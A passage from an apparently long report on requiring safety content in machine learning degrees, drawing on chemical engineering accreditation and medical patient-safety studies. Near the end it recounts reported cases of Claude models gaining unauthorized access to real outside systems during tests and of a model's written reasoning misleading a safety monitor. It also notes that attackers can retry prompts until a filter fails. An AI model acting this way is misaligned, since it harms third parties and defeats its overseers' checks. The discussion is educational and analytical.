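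A randomized trial in Ireland, summarized in the review of nursing simulation, is more convincing. Nursing and medical students learned to communicate about a patient whose condition is getting worse. The required standard was reached by two of 29 students who had only online lessons, three of 23 who also had ordinary simulation, and 15 of 25 whose simulation training was based on demonstrating competence. This is good evidence that the teaching method can matter a great deal, at least for a skill that an examiner can watch. It also suggests that a survey showing that a program "uses simulation" is a poor guide to what its students can do.

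### The I-PASS handoff program

The strongest evidence that safety training can reduce harm concerns one narrow task, the handoff, in which a resident finishing a shift passes responsibility for patients to another resident. If the first resident forgets to mention that a child's breathing has been getting worse, the second may not check in time.

I-PASS is a fixed order for the handoff conversation: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested it at nine children's hospital units in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year. The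 hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the results.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Nonpreventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The figures cover 10,740 admissions. The rate of harm that nobody could have prevented, in the last row, stayed flat. Handoffs can't affect that kind of harm, so this suggests that the nurses who collected the data had not started recording less. Handoffs did not take longer.

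Results varied widely among the nine hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six and rose slightly, but not significantly, at two, although handoffs had improved at those two as well. The two hospitals with the highest initial rates, over 50 errors per 100 admissions, had two of the largest reductions. Without them, the overall rate fell from about 17.3 to 15.1, a reduction of 13% instead of 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall even without intervention, so the smaller figure may be closer to what another hospital could expect.

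Better handoffs also don't easily explain why errors in taking a patient's history or doing a physical examination fell from 43 to zero. The nurses knew which period they were in. The doctors who classified the incidents did not, but they initially agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how people recorded or classified errors. The program probably still reduced harm, because preventable adverse events fell by much more than chance would explain.

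However, I-PASS included more than teaching. Residents had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. The hospitals also trained senior doctors to observe handoffs and give feedback, ran a poster campaign, and required residents to use the new procedure. Seven of the hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their electronic records, so even a resident who had learned nothing from the workshop would have seen a field for how sick the patient was.

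Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the program were essential. Their data give a reason to doubt that lessons alone would have been enough. Before the program began, 60% of residents said they had already received handoff training, yet the hospitals still had 24.5 errors per 100 admissions. That training may have been poor, since only 28% rated its quality as very good or excellent. Or residents may have known how to do a good handoff but had nothing in their daily routine that required it.

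The reviews of patient safety education mostly leave out programs like this one. Aldardeir and colleagues, for instance, excluded studies of single safety topics. So the lack of evidence that safety education benefits patients applies mainly to general courses on how errors happen. A narrow program with a fixed procedure and a specific error to count is much easier to test and probably more likely to work.

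### Why more error reports need not mean less harm

Many studies count error reports because hospitals already collect them. In a 2010 study by Jericho and colleagues, which Kirkman and colleagues summarize, about 51 anesthesiology residents attended a 90-minute lecture based on real cases. The residents had submitted no reports in the two years before the lecture. Over the next seven quarters they submitted 28 per quarter, with no sign of a decline.

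As with I-PASS, the lecture was accompanied by other changes. The department told residents that it expected reports, held quarterly conferences to discuss them, and arranged for the hospital's safety office to respond almost immediately. The quick responses may have mattered more than the lecture, given how many residents told ACGME's visitors that they never heard back.

The residents clearly changed their behavior, but the number of reports depends both on how many errors occur and on what share of them people report. The earlier total of zero did not mean that there had been no errors, and the later total of 28 could mean that residents reported 28% of 100 errors, 35% of 80, or 20% of 140. Patients would be better off with 80 errors than with 140, but the hospital couldn't tell from the reports which had occurred.

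*Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review of whether staff who feel safe to speak up also give safer care, raises the same problem, that an increase in reports could mean staff are more open or care is worse. A hospital that judged its departments by low numbers of reports would reward them for not reporting. More reports are still a reasonable goal for a course, because a hospital can't fix a hazard it doesn't know about. But finding out whether patients benefit requires another way of counting harm, such as reading patients' records, as the I-PASS nurses did five days a week.

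### How many events a study needs

Counting harm is slow when harm is rare. Suppose a study compares two equal groups, one taught and one not, and the teaching reduces the rate of harm by a fraction *r*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmful events needed in the untaught group is roughly

7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

Because of the square in the denominator, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of events. The table applies the formula to hospital patients and to chemical accidents. For hospital patients, it uses the I-PASS starting rate of 4.7 preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. For chemical accidents, it uses the CSB's count of 167 serious reactive incidents between 1980 and 2001, or about 7.6 a year, and assumes that half of the country's engineers have taken a course.

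| Reduction in harm | Events needed in the untaught group | Hospital admissions needed in each group | Years of US reactive accidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 30% | 148 | 3,200 | 39 |
| 20% | 353 | 7,500 | 93 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 32,000 | 390 |

A hospital study can realistically detect a 30% reduction, which is what I-PASS achieved. A general safety course that residents took years earlier would probably have a much smaller effect. Detecting a 10% reduction would require 64,000 admissions across both groups, about six times as many as I-PASS had, and the real number would be higher because this estimate leaves out differences between hospitals. A study of events as rare as operations on the wrong patient would need far more admissions.

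### What exists for process safety

Chemical engineering has good surveys of what departments teach and some surveys of what engineers think of their own education. A few instructors have published grades or students' ratings of their own confidence. None of this evidence covers behavior at work or accidents.

The last column of the table suggests why. Suppose that 100,000 chemical engineering graduates work in US plants at any one time, half of whom took a safety course in their degree. If the course cut serious reactive accidents by a fifth, which would be impressive for a few weeks of teaching, a study of this workforce would take 93 years, or 9.3 million working years in total, to prove it. A single department with 1,000 graduates in plants would expect one such accident about every 13 years, which is too few to show whether its course works.

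Even these figures are optimistic because they are based on attributing each accident to one engineer. At T2 Laboratories, one owner was a chemical engineer and the other was a chemist, who ran the laboratory tests. When only some of the people behind a decision have taken a safety course, it isn't obvious whether to count an accident against the trained or the untrained group. Departments that require a course also tend to be larger, and their graduates may get jobs at companies with better safety programs, which could entirely explain a lower accident rate among them.

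Near misses and small leaks are more common than explosions, so researchers who could count them would need much less time to tell whether safety teaching had an effect. But companies hold most of those records and have little reason to share them. Researchers would also face the same difficulty as in hospitals, since a plant with many reported near misses may just have staff who report them honestly.

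Process safety teaching may still be useful despite the lack of evidence. A course that prevented one explosion in ten would be well worth its cost, but no feasible study would detect the effect. Without such evidence, the case for these courses relies on reasoning about accidents like T2, where nobody recognized the hazard, rather than on a measured fall in accidents.

### Studies that a department could run

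A department can test how students respond to a hazard, which takes far fewer people than measuring outcomes such as accidents. An instructor could give final-year students a reactor design whose relief device is set to open at far too high a pressure, without telling them that anything is wrong. If half of untaught students and 70% of taught students would notice the flaw, a trial would need about 90 students in each group. Several departments could pool their classes, randomly assign students to take the safety module in the fall or the spring, and test everyone in between. A second test a year later would show how much they had forgotten.

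Students can also help measure other people's behavior. Upreti Oli and colleagues describe a US hospital where medical students secretly watched 198 operations over two years and recorded whether surgical teams completed the required checks. The observations cost the hospital little and showed what the teams did, whereas a questionnaire would have relied on the teams' own accounts.

Machine learning instructors can measure outcomes more easily in one respect, because a student's chatbot can produce hundreds of errors in an afternoon. An instructor could teach hazard analysis to one group of students before they build their chatbots and to another group afterward, then count the dangerous answers from each group's chatbots. A third group, based on I-PASS, would get no extra lesson but would have to complete a safety checklist before submitting. If that group did as well as the group taught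 beforehand, the result would show that changing the procedure can reduce dangerous answers as much as teaching does.

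## What could require safety content in machine learning degrees

No rule requires departments to include safety in their machine learning degrees. That may soon change, because ABET is adding its first program criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. Curriculum guidelines, employers, research funders, conferences and the law could also push departments to include it.

### ABET's first criteria for AI degrees

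In October 2024 ABET made CSAB the lead society for AI and machine learning degrees, responsible for writing their program criteria. ABET released a draft for comment a year later, and its computing commission approved a revised version in July 2026. The last step was a vote by ABET's Computing Area Delegation on November 6. CSAB expected the delegation to approve the criteria, which would then take effect in fall 2027. The result doesn't seem to have been announced publicly, but a rejection would be surprising, since CSAB's *About Us* lists one person as both CSAB's president and the delegation's chair.

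The July text, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), applies to computing degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in the title. These degrees must include at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing (about a third of a typical bachelor's degree) and nine of mathematics and statistics. The 42 hours must cover seven fundamental topics, some advanced ones, and at least one area in which people apply AI. Six of the fundamental topics are technical, such as machine learning and data engineering. The seventh is "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI".

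The seventh topic in the earlier draft, in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), was "Ethics and responsible AI". The later version adds security, which usefully covers deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions in a leaflet that a pharmacy chatbot reads. But even a perfectly secure chatbot can make up a dose, and neither version mentions safety, hazards or risk.

CSAB also changed the student outcome, the ability that graduates must have. The draft required graduates to be able to design and implement AI systems, and the July text requires them to be able to "design, implement, and evaluate" those systems. This may be the more important change, because programs have to measure student outcomes but only have to cover topics.

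### What each wording requires a program to show

The table compares the AI wording with the chemical engineering clause and with two other sets of criteria that CSAB is responsible for.

| Degree | Wording | Where it appears | Must programs measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | "including the hazards associated with these processes" | Curriculum, in the sentence on design, analysis and control | No |
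| Cybersecurity | "maintain operations in the presence of risks and threats" | Student outcome | Yes |
| Data science | "Data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness" | Curriculum, among concepts that students apply throughout their work with data | No |
| AI and machine learning | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" | Curriculum, as the last of seven topics | No |

A chemical engineering department has to show that students learn about hazards as part of applying science to processes. A lecture on professional ethics would be weak evidence of that. An AI department, by contrast, could point to a separate course on responsible AI, which a philosopher might teach without discussing how to test a model. Students might finish even an excellent course of this kind without looking for hazards in something they had built.

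An AI program may not need a new course. ABET already requires all computing degrees to cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on society, and to measure whether students can make judgments based on legal and ethical principles. Where program criteria overlap with these general rules, a program has to satisfy the shared requirement only once. A department could therefore argue that its existing ethics and security courses cover most of the seventh topic and add a few lectures on AI. A strict reviewer might ask for more, but the criteria set no minimum number of hours.

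The word "evaluate" in the student outcome doesn't require much safety content either. A student who measures only a chatbot's overall accuracy has evaluated it, even if its few errors are dangerous. A department could use a separate count of dangerous answers as evidence that students meet the outcome, but it doesn't have to.

The cybersecurity criteria show that CSAB could have gone further. They include a student outcome on working in the presence of risks and threats, and they require the curriculum to cover applying the concepts of risk, "adversarial thinking" and "systems thinking". Cybersecurity degrees exist to deal with risk, so agreement on that wording was probably easier to reach.

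### What a hazards clause for AI might say

The smallest useful change would be for CSAB to copy AIChE and extend an existing line. It could add "including the hazards associated with these solutions" to the design and implementation of AI solutions, one of the seven AI topics. That would put safety in the courses where students build things and leave departments free to decide how to teach it.

A stronger version would go in the student outcome, which would require graduates to be able to design, implement and evaluate AI systems, "and identify, test for and reduce the hazards associated with them". A program would then need examples of students doing this. For a team that built the pharmacy chatbot, these might be a hazard analysis of the design, a count of the dangerous answers that got past both filters, and a decision about whether the chatbot was safe enough to release.

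Neither version defines "hazard". Chemical engineers broadly agree on what the word means, but in AI it could mean biased decisions, help with cyberattacks, or a model that people can't control. Departments would probably pick the hazards they already knew about. CSAB could leave the details to separate guidance, as happened in chemical engineering.

A demanding clause also risks putting off AI departments, which can choose not to apply for accreditation. AIChE faced less of this risk because a chemical engineering department that objected to the hazards clause could not easily give up accreditation. A stronger clause might therefore improve teaching at the departments that accept it but reduce the number that do.

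### Which universities ABET would reach

ABET has much less influence over computing than over engineering. Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues explain in *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs* that nearly all US engineering programs are accredited, partly because accreditation makes it easier for graduates to get an engineering license. Computing graduates don't need a license. When the paper came out in 2018, ABET accredited computing programs at 305 US institutions.

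The paper also reports that 12 of 21 leading computer science departments had no accreditation, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington. Most or all of the 21 universities had accredited engineering programs, so those without it in computer science evidently thought it was worth the trouble only in engineering. The list may have changed since 2018, and some leading departments do value accreditation. MIT and Berkeley had it in 2018, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Computer and Information Science* page lists an accredited computer science degree.

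A department can also give up accreditation, as Tufts University decided to do for its computer science degree soon after ABET had accredited it through 2024. Tufts said that alumni, students and faculty did not consider accreditation necessary, and that leaving would give the department more flexibility. Other departments avoid accreditation because it takes a lot of time and data, according to Oudshoorn and colleagues.

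There is, however, a good argument for accreditation. News stories revealed that computer science students at Stanford and the University of Texas were graduating without any coursework in ethics. The accreditor ABET had required such coursework for decades, but neither department was accredited. Two cases don't prove that accreditation would have made the difference, but an outside review should catch gaps like these.

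Seeking accreditation can lead a university to change its curriculum a great deal. Alcorn State, a historically Black university in Mississippi, spent two years revising all 21 required courses and eight electives in its computer science degree. According to the university's *Alcorn State Computer Science Program Earns ABET Accreditation* (2025), the faculty added courses in subjects including computer ethics and cybersecurity. The university says that accreditation makes its graduates more competitive for jobs. Stanford's graduates don't need that help, so ABET's rules will probably have the most effect at less famous universities.

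Few AI degrees will have accreditation for some time. ABET had no criteria for them, and its *2025 Accreditation Statistics* (2026) has no category for them. Data science is a reasonable guide to what happens next. Its first round of accreditation included only two US programs, according to LINK nky's *NKU’s data science program among first to receive prestigious ABET accreditation* (2022). Northern Kentucky University was chosen for that round in 2020 and announced its accreditation in 2022. If AI follows a similar path, the first of the several hundred AI programs that US universities now offer will probably be accredited in 2028 or later.

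The rule about titles creates another gap. A student who takes six machine learning courses in a computer science or statistics degree may get the same job as a student with an AI degree, but the AI criteria don't apply to the first student's program. The chemical engineering clause leaves a smaller gap, because someone who wants to be a chemical engineer usually takes a degree with that name.

The new AI criteria are for bachelor's degrees, but many people enter the field with a master's degree or a doctorate. Departments in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* awarded about 46,000 bachelor's degrees and about 27,500 master's degrees in computing that year. CSAB has also proposed new general criteria for master's degrees in computing, which include ethics, security and effects on society but nothing specific to AI.

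Some departments will require the subject anyway. Berkeley plans to start a one-year master's in AI and machine learning in fall 2027, with responsible AI as a required subject, according to a June letter from the University of California Academic Senate (2026). No accreditor required this, which is encouraging, but as with the free curricula in medicine, the department could later drop the subject.

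### Proposed rules for all computing degrees

ABET may have more influence through its general criteria, which apply to every computing degree it accredits. CSAB reports that the computing commission approved three proposed changes to these criteria in July 2026. ABET will take comments for a year and make a final decision in fall 2027.

One change would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the techniques, skills and tools that students must learn. Because the phrase appears in that list, it seems to be mostly about students using AI well in their own work, such as by checking code that a model has written. A department could meet the requirement without teaching students how to build a safe AI system.

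Another change would define "professional responsibilities" as obligations to individuals, organizations, society and the environment, as expressed in established codes of ethics. Programs already have to measure whether students recognize their professional responsibilities. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose code is the best known in computing, tells its members to analyze the possible risks of their systems and to take extraordinary care with machine learning. If ABET adopts the definition, a department could reasonably treat hazard analysis as part of what it already has to measure. It could instead set an essay on plagiarism, so the effect would depend on the faculty and on what reviewers accept.

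People who want stronger wording can send comments. The AI criteria changed between the draft and the July version, perhaps because of comments, so the text can still change. CSAB's four member societies are ACM, the IEEE Computer Society, and two societies for statistics and operations research. None is an AI society, and CSAB has no counterpart to CCPS.

A new federal rule on accreditors will probably not affect these plans. From July 2027, accreditors of individual programs that want recognition from the US Department of Education can no longer depend on professional associations for money, staff or office space. Blake (2026) reports in *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* that the accreditor of veterinary schools is already separating from its association. ABET relies heavily on professional societies, but in 2018 it neither had nor wanted federal recognition,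 because it plays no part in federal student loans. If ABET did seek recognition, it might have to rethink the arrangement that let AIChE write the hazards clause.

### Curriculum guidelines

ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) publish joint guidelines for computer science degrees. The current edition, CS2023, divides the subject into 17 knowledge areas. The artificial intelligence area includes a unit on applications and their effects on society. Another area covers society, ethics and the profession, and the guidelines encourage departments to teach it within technical courses as well as separately.

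The CS2023 guidelines are voluntary, so a department can adopt the AI material and skip the unit on society without consequences. They also cover computer science degrees in general, so they can't go into much detail about testing a language model. New editions have come out five to ten years apart, and AI changes a lot in that time.

Curriculum guidelines may matter more through their influence on accreditation. Oudshoorn and colleagues write that ABET's curriculum requirements for computer science drew on the 2013 edition of the guidelines but included only some of its topics, because ABET wanted departments to have room to experiment. QSEN's competencies influenced nursing accreditation in a similar way. A detailed set of AI safety competencies, with examples of what students should be able to do, could therefore be worth writing even if few departments adopted it at first, because CSAB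 could draw on it the next time it revised the AI criteria.

### Employers and the lack of a license

A license would be the strongest form of pressure, but nobody needs one to build or release an AI system. The closest attempt was a US licensing examination in software engineering, which ran from 2013 until the examiners dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers could work without a license, so they had little reason to sit a difficult exam. A voluntary license in machine learning would probably fail for the same reason. A compulsory one would need new state laws and agreement about what a competent machine learning engineer must know, and the agreement may be harder to get.

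Employers could have a quicker effect, because students pay attention to what gets them hired. If several large companies asked every applicant for a machine learning job to find the flaws in a proposed design, students would soon demand courses that prepared them for it. Departments without accreditation would face the same demand.

Companies first have to want graduates who know about safety. Chemical companies paid for teaching materials after complaining about what new graduates knew. AI companies don't seem to have made a similar joint complaint about machine learning graduates. Some hire safety specialists, which may lead departments to offer an elective for the few students who want those jobs. Departments are more likely to require a course if companies expect ordinary engineers to know the subject.

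Customers could push companies to hire graduates with safety training. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, requires an organization to decide what competence its staff need and to keep evidence that they have it. A hospital that buys AI software could require its suppliers to meet the standard. A supplier might then prefer graduates who had studied hazard analysis, though a short in-house course would often be a cheaper way to produce the evidence.

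### Research funders and conferences

Funders can influence departments that ABET doesn't accredit. Stanford doesn't need accreditation for its computer science degree, but its researchers want federal grants.

One precedent is a 2007 US law that requires universities applying for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to train the students those grants support in the responsible conduct of research, which covers subjects such as falsified data and credit for authorship. NSF let universities decide what to teach, and many rely largely on online modules. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, expects the trainees it supports to receive at least eight hours of instruction and doesn't accept online modules alone.

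A funder could add a similar condition to machine learning grants, such as requiring a short course on testing models for dangerous behavior. This would mostly affect doctoral students, many of whom go on to build AI systems or teach. It would not reach most undergraduates or anyone whose research a company funds. The wording would matter, because a condition as loose as NSF's could easily produce another module that students click through.

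Conferences also have power over doctoral students, who need to publish. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its statement on the wider effects of research with a checklist. The current version includes questions about harmful uses of the research and safeguards for releasing risky models. The organizers reject papers that leave the checklist out, but they don't reject a paper just because an answer is "no".

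These rules make authors think about harm at least briefly, usually just before a deadline, when the research is finished. They don't require any training. ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement but offers a standard sentence for authors who think their paper has no effects worth highlighting. A student can satisfy the rule by copying that sentence, without learning how to assess harm. Conferences could ask for more, such as the results of a test for harmful outputs, at least for papers that release a new model. Supervisors would then have a practical reason to teach students how to run these tests.

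### Legal duties on staff competence

The best-known legal requirement is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025. It required companies that develop or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which the Act defines to include awareness of the harm that AI can cause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and having governments encourage AI literacy instead, and EU lawmakers amended the provision in 2026.

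Even in its original form, Article 4 placed no duty on universities. A company could comply with a short course for employees, and the right level depended on what they already knew and how they used the system. An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters needs to know that it can make things up, but an engineer who builds the chatbot needs to know how to find out when it does, which a general literacy course is unlikely to teach.

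The Act has a more specific rule for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Organizations that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This could create demand for courses, but the people who supervise a hiring system will often be personnel managers rather than machine learning graduates.

A law could instead require public universities to teach safety or to seek accreditation. Oudshoorn and colleagues mention that some states may require public institutions to get accreditation where it exists. California clearly didn't, since only some of its state universities had accredited computer science degrees. Such a law would reach universities that ABET can't, but legislators would be deciding part of the curriculum, which faculty would probably resist.

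### Whether an accident investigator could ask for a change

The chemical engineering clause began with a recommendation from accident investigators, and no organization plays the same role for AI. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm but can't make a company hand over its records. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models rather than investigating why an accident happened and publishing recommendations to everyone who could help prevent another.

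In transportation, the US National Transportation Safety Board comes closest to being able to prompt a safety requirement for machine learning degrees. It investigated the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, and sent recommendations to Uber, the state, a federal regulator and an association of motor vehicle officials, but not to any university or accreditor. The board can make recommendations to organizations it doesn't regulate, so after a future crash it could write to the accreditor ABET if it found that the engineers' education was part of the problem. It has no authority to investigate harm outside transportation, such as harm caused by a pharmacy chatbot.

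Like the CSB, a new investigator for AI could be useful without the power to fine anyone or write regulations. It would need access to company records and staff, and permission to make recommendations to anyone, and it would have to ask what the engineers had studied. The CSB could argue for changing degrees because it knew that T2's staff included chemical engineers. A report on an AI accident that covered only the model and the company's procedures would give CSAB no reason to change its criteria.

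## Objections to using these fields as models

Borrowing from chemical engineering and medicine makes sense only if machine learning resembles them in the relevant ways. There are at least seven reasons to doubt that it does. Researchers have published several, and a skeptical department could easily raise the rest.

### AI has few settled safety methods

Machine learning professors have no method to teach for alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers intend, that is as lasting as the calculation for sizing a relief valve. Chemical engineering students who learn that calculation now will still be able to use it in thirty years.

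Researchers at leading AI companies say that basic safety problems remain unsolved. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who considers generalization the fundamental challenge. A model can fail to apply the values it learned in training to new situations, so people can't be sure how it will act in them. At Anthropic, a team that studies the inner workings of models has shifted away from its long-term aim of understanding them fully, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because stronger models can do more of a task without writing it down. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. *Report on NSF Workshop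 on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists basic engineering questions that are still open, including how to build safety requirements into learning algorithms and how to certify the result.

Patient safety also began with few proven methods. In 2001, a federally commissioned review of more than 80 safety practices found early evidence for some of them but an "enormous gap" in knowledge, as Shortell, Stevens, Walshe and colleagues recalled about ten years later. Doctors then argued in JAMA over how much proof a practice needs. Shojania, Duncan and McDonald, who had worked on the review, defended the standards of evidence-based medicine in *Safe but sound*. Leape, Berwick and Bates praised the review in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?* (2002) but thought that hospitals should not wait for that level of proof. About a quarter of medical schools already had a patient safety curriculum by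 2006, eight years before the I-PASS handoff results came out.

This reply is only partly convincing, because hospitals could count infections before they knew how to prevent them, while AI researchers often distrust their own measurements. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions monitoring tools that models learn to evade and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the shortcomings of each of the company's approaches: fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

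The objection is a good reason not to teach today's alignment methods as if they were as reliable as relief valve calculations, since graduates might trust them too much, but it is a weaker reason to teach nothing. A test at a higher temperature would have shown T2's chemist the second reaction, without any better theory. Machine learning students can likewise learn to ask what nobody has tested.

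### Experts disagree about which harms matter

Chemical engineers agree that they should prevent reactor explosions, but AI experts disagree about which harms to focus on. The proposed harms range from biased decisions to human extinction, and some experts think others are working on the wrong problem. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the focus on hypothetical future systems because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real ones. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research, describes other papers that treat existential risk as a fundamental problem of the field. If two departments each required a course on AI safety, the courses could therefore have almost no material in common.

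The precedents from medicine and chemical engineering don't resolve this objection, because people in those fields agreed on what the basic harm was even when they disagreed about how to count it or how much risk to accept. Leape and the critics of *To Err Is Human* disagreed about whether to count patients who had only weeks to live, and chemical companies' targets for acceptable risk differ by orders of magnitude.

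Very different harms often call for the same skills. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected patients for extra care and used their past health care costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't notice that their choice of measure hid it. In a HAZOP, students would state the intent as ranking patients by medical need. The guide word "other than" should then prompt them to ask what else the model might be ranking. Someone worried about a model that deceives its developers could start with the same question.

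*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a definition that covers any effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on both bias and catastrophes. That definition would suit a required course better than either side's list. Someone would still have to decide how many weeks to spend on each harm, and hazard analysis can't settle that.

### No AI disaster compares with Bhopal

A skeptic could argue that chemical engineering and medicine changed because their death tolls were impossible to ignore. No AI accident has killed nearly as many people as the Bhopal disaster did, so AI departments and their accreditors feel much less pressure to change.

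But T2, the accident that led most directly to the chemical engineering rule, killed four people. It had that effect because outside investigators explained what had gone wrong and recommended a change to people who could make it. A fairly small event could do the same in AI if someone investigated it well.

Some of the best candidates are four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

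These are good teaching cases partly because Anthropic changed its diagnosis. In July 2026 it disclosed three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had found a fourth incident its first search had missed, and had concluded that the models were misaligned because they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic admitted it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. An instructor could give students the July explanation, ask what evidence would show whether it was right, and then hand out the September version.

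Students could also debate what caused the incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar mainly blames poor containment and says familiar security practices would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but argues that a model should behave well even when other protections fail. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports Anthropic's point. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a Claude model took unauthorized actions in that test even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one analyst mocked the July report as boasting.

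The incidents are less useful for prompting new rules, because most of the public information comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to staff and records. This is closer to the Chemical Safety Board's investigation of T2 Laboratories, but METR depends on Anthropic's consent and has no particular reason to ask what the engineers studied. Although instructors can already teach the incidents as cases, accreditors still have no outside report recommending what to change.

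### Machine learning changes too quickly

ABET added its hazards clause 27 years after Bhopal, but machine learning courses can go out of date in a year or two. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) says that AI technology, regulation and ethics all change faster than universities revise their curricula. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same complaint from roundtables with 202 people who work on AI education. One instructor had to update an AI course every year. Another participant said that any curriculum you can find is probably already out of date.

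Research on the inner workings of models, for example, has changed direction in less time than it takes to finish a degree. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. A student who started a degree in fall 2024 and learned that full reverse-engineering was the main goal of this research would have seen both teams move away from that goal before graduating.

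The safety methods in the older fields have lasted much longer than a particular model does. HAZOP dates from the 1960s, and the hazards clause has needed no change since 2011 because it doesn't name any technique. Suppose half of an AI safety course covers lasting methods, such as stating what a system is meant to do and looking for departures from it, and the other half covers current models. If the share of the material on models that is still current halves every two years, 75% of the course would be current after two years and about 63% after four. If the whole course covered current models, the figures would be 50% and 25%.

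The speed at which machine learning changes is a strong objection to copying detailed competency lists or examinations, which someone would have to keep rewriting, but a much weaker objection to a short clause combined with cases that instructors replace one at a time. Roundtable participants recommended case studies, though mainly for teaching ethics. A professor can also add a case this term without waiting for a rule.

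### Most graduates won't build the strongest models

A few companies train the most powerful models. One could argue that the most important safety decisions are how to train these models and when to release them, and that a required undergraduate course would mostly reach people who never make those decisions.

Teaching safety to everyone could even make it easier to blame the wrong people. Kroll and colleagues warn that the AI industry tends to push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users. They give the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous recommendation. If every graduate has taken a safety course, a company that sells an unsafe model can more easily say that its customers' engineers should have known better.

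T2 had only 12 employees, so it is a good reply to the first argument. Small teams also build many AI systems by adapting a model that another company trained. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may change such a model without notice. A pharmacy chatbot that passed every test last month could behave differently today. Someone at the pharmacy has to notice the change, repeat the tests and decide whether to keep the chatbot running. The supplier can't easily do this, because it may not know which leaflets the chatbot uses or what customers ask.

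*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that engineering degrees should teach students to build guardrails, audit trails and oversight mechanisms, because engineers build them in practice. It also proposes assessing students on who answers for a system and on what evidence. That would help with the problem of blame, because graduates would learn to ask whether they have the authority to fix what they are responsible for.

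The objection holds for the most extreme risks. Requiring safety teaching in bachelor's degrees could reduce harm from the many systems that ordinary companies deploy, but it would do little to change how the leading companies train their models. Doctoral programs and training inside those companies are more likely to reach the people who make those decisions.

### AI systems can have opponents and goals

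An AI system may face people who want it to fail, and it may pursue a goal in ways that get past the people checking it. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

Failure rates are misleading when attackers can keep trying until a safeguard fails. If a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings, each with the same independent chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A relief valve with the same failure rate protects a reactor much better, because nobody repeatedly overheats the reactor until the valve sticks.

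A model can also mislead its monitor through its written reasoning, which is not a way that a reactor's temperature gauge can fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the 2026 incidents, it found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying incident. The reasoning persuaded the monitor that the model was in a simulated environment and was therefore doing no real harm.

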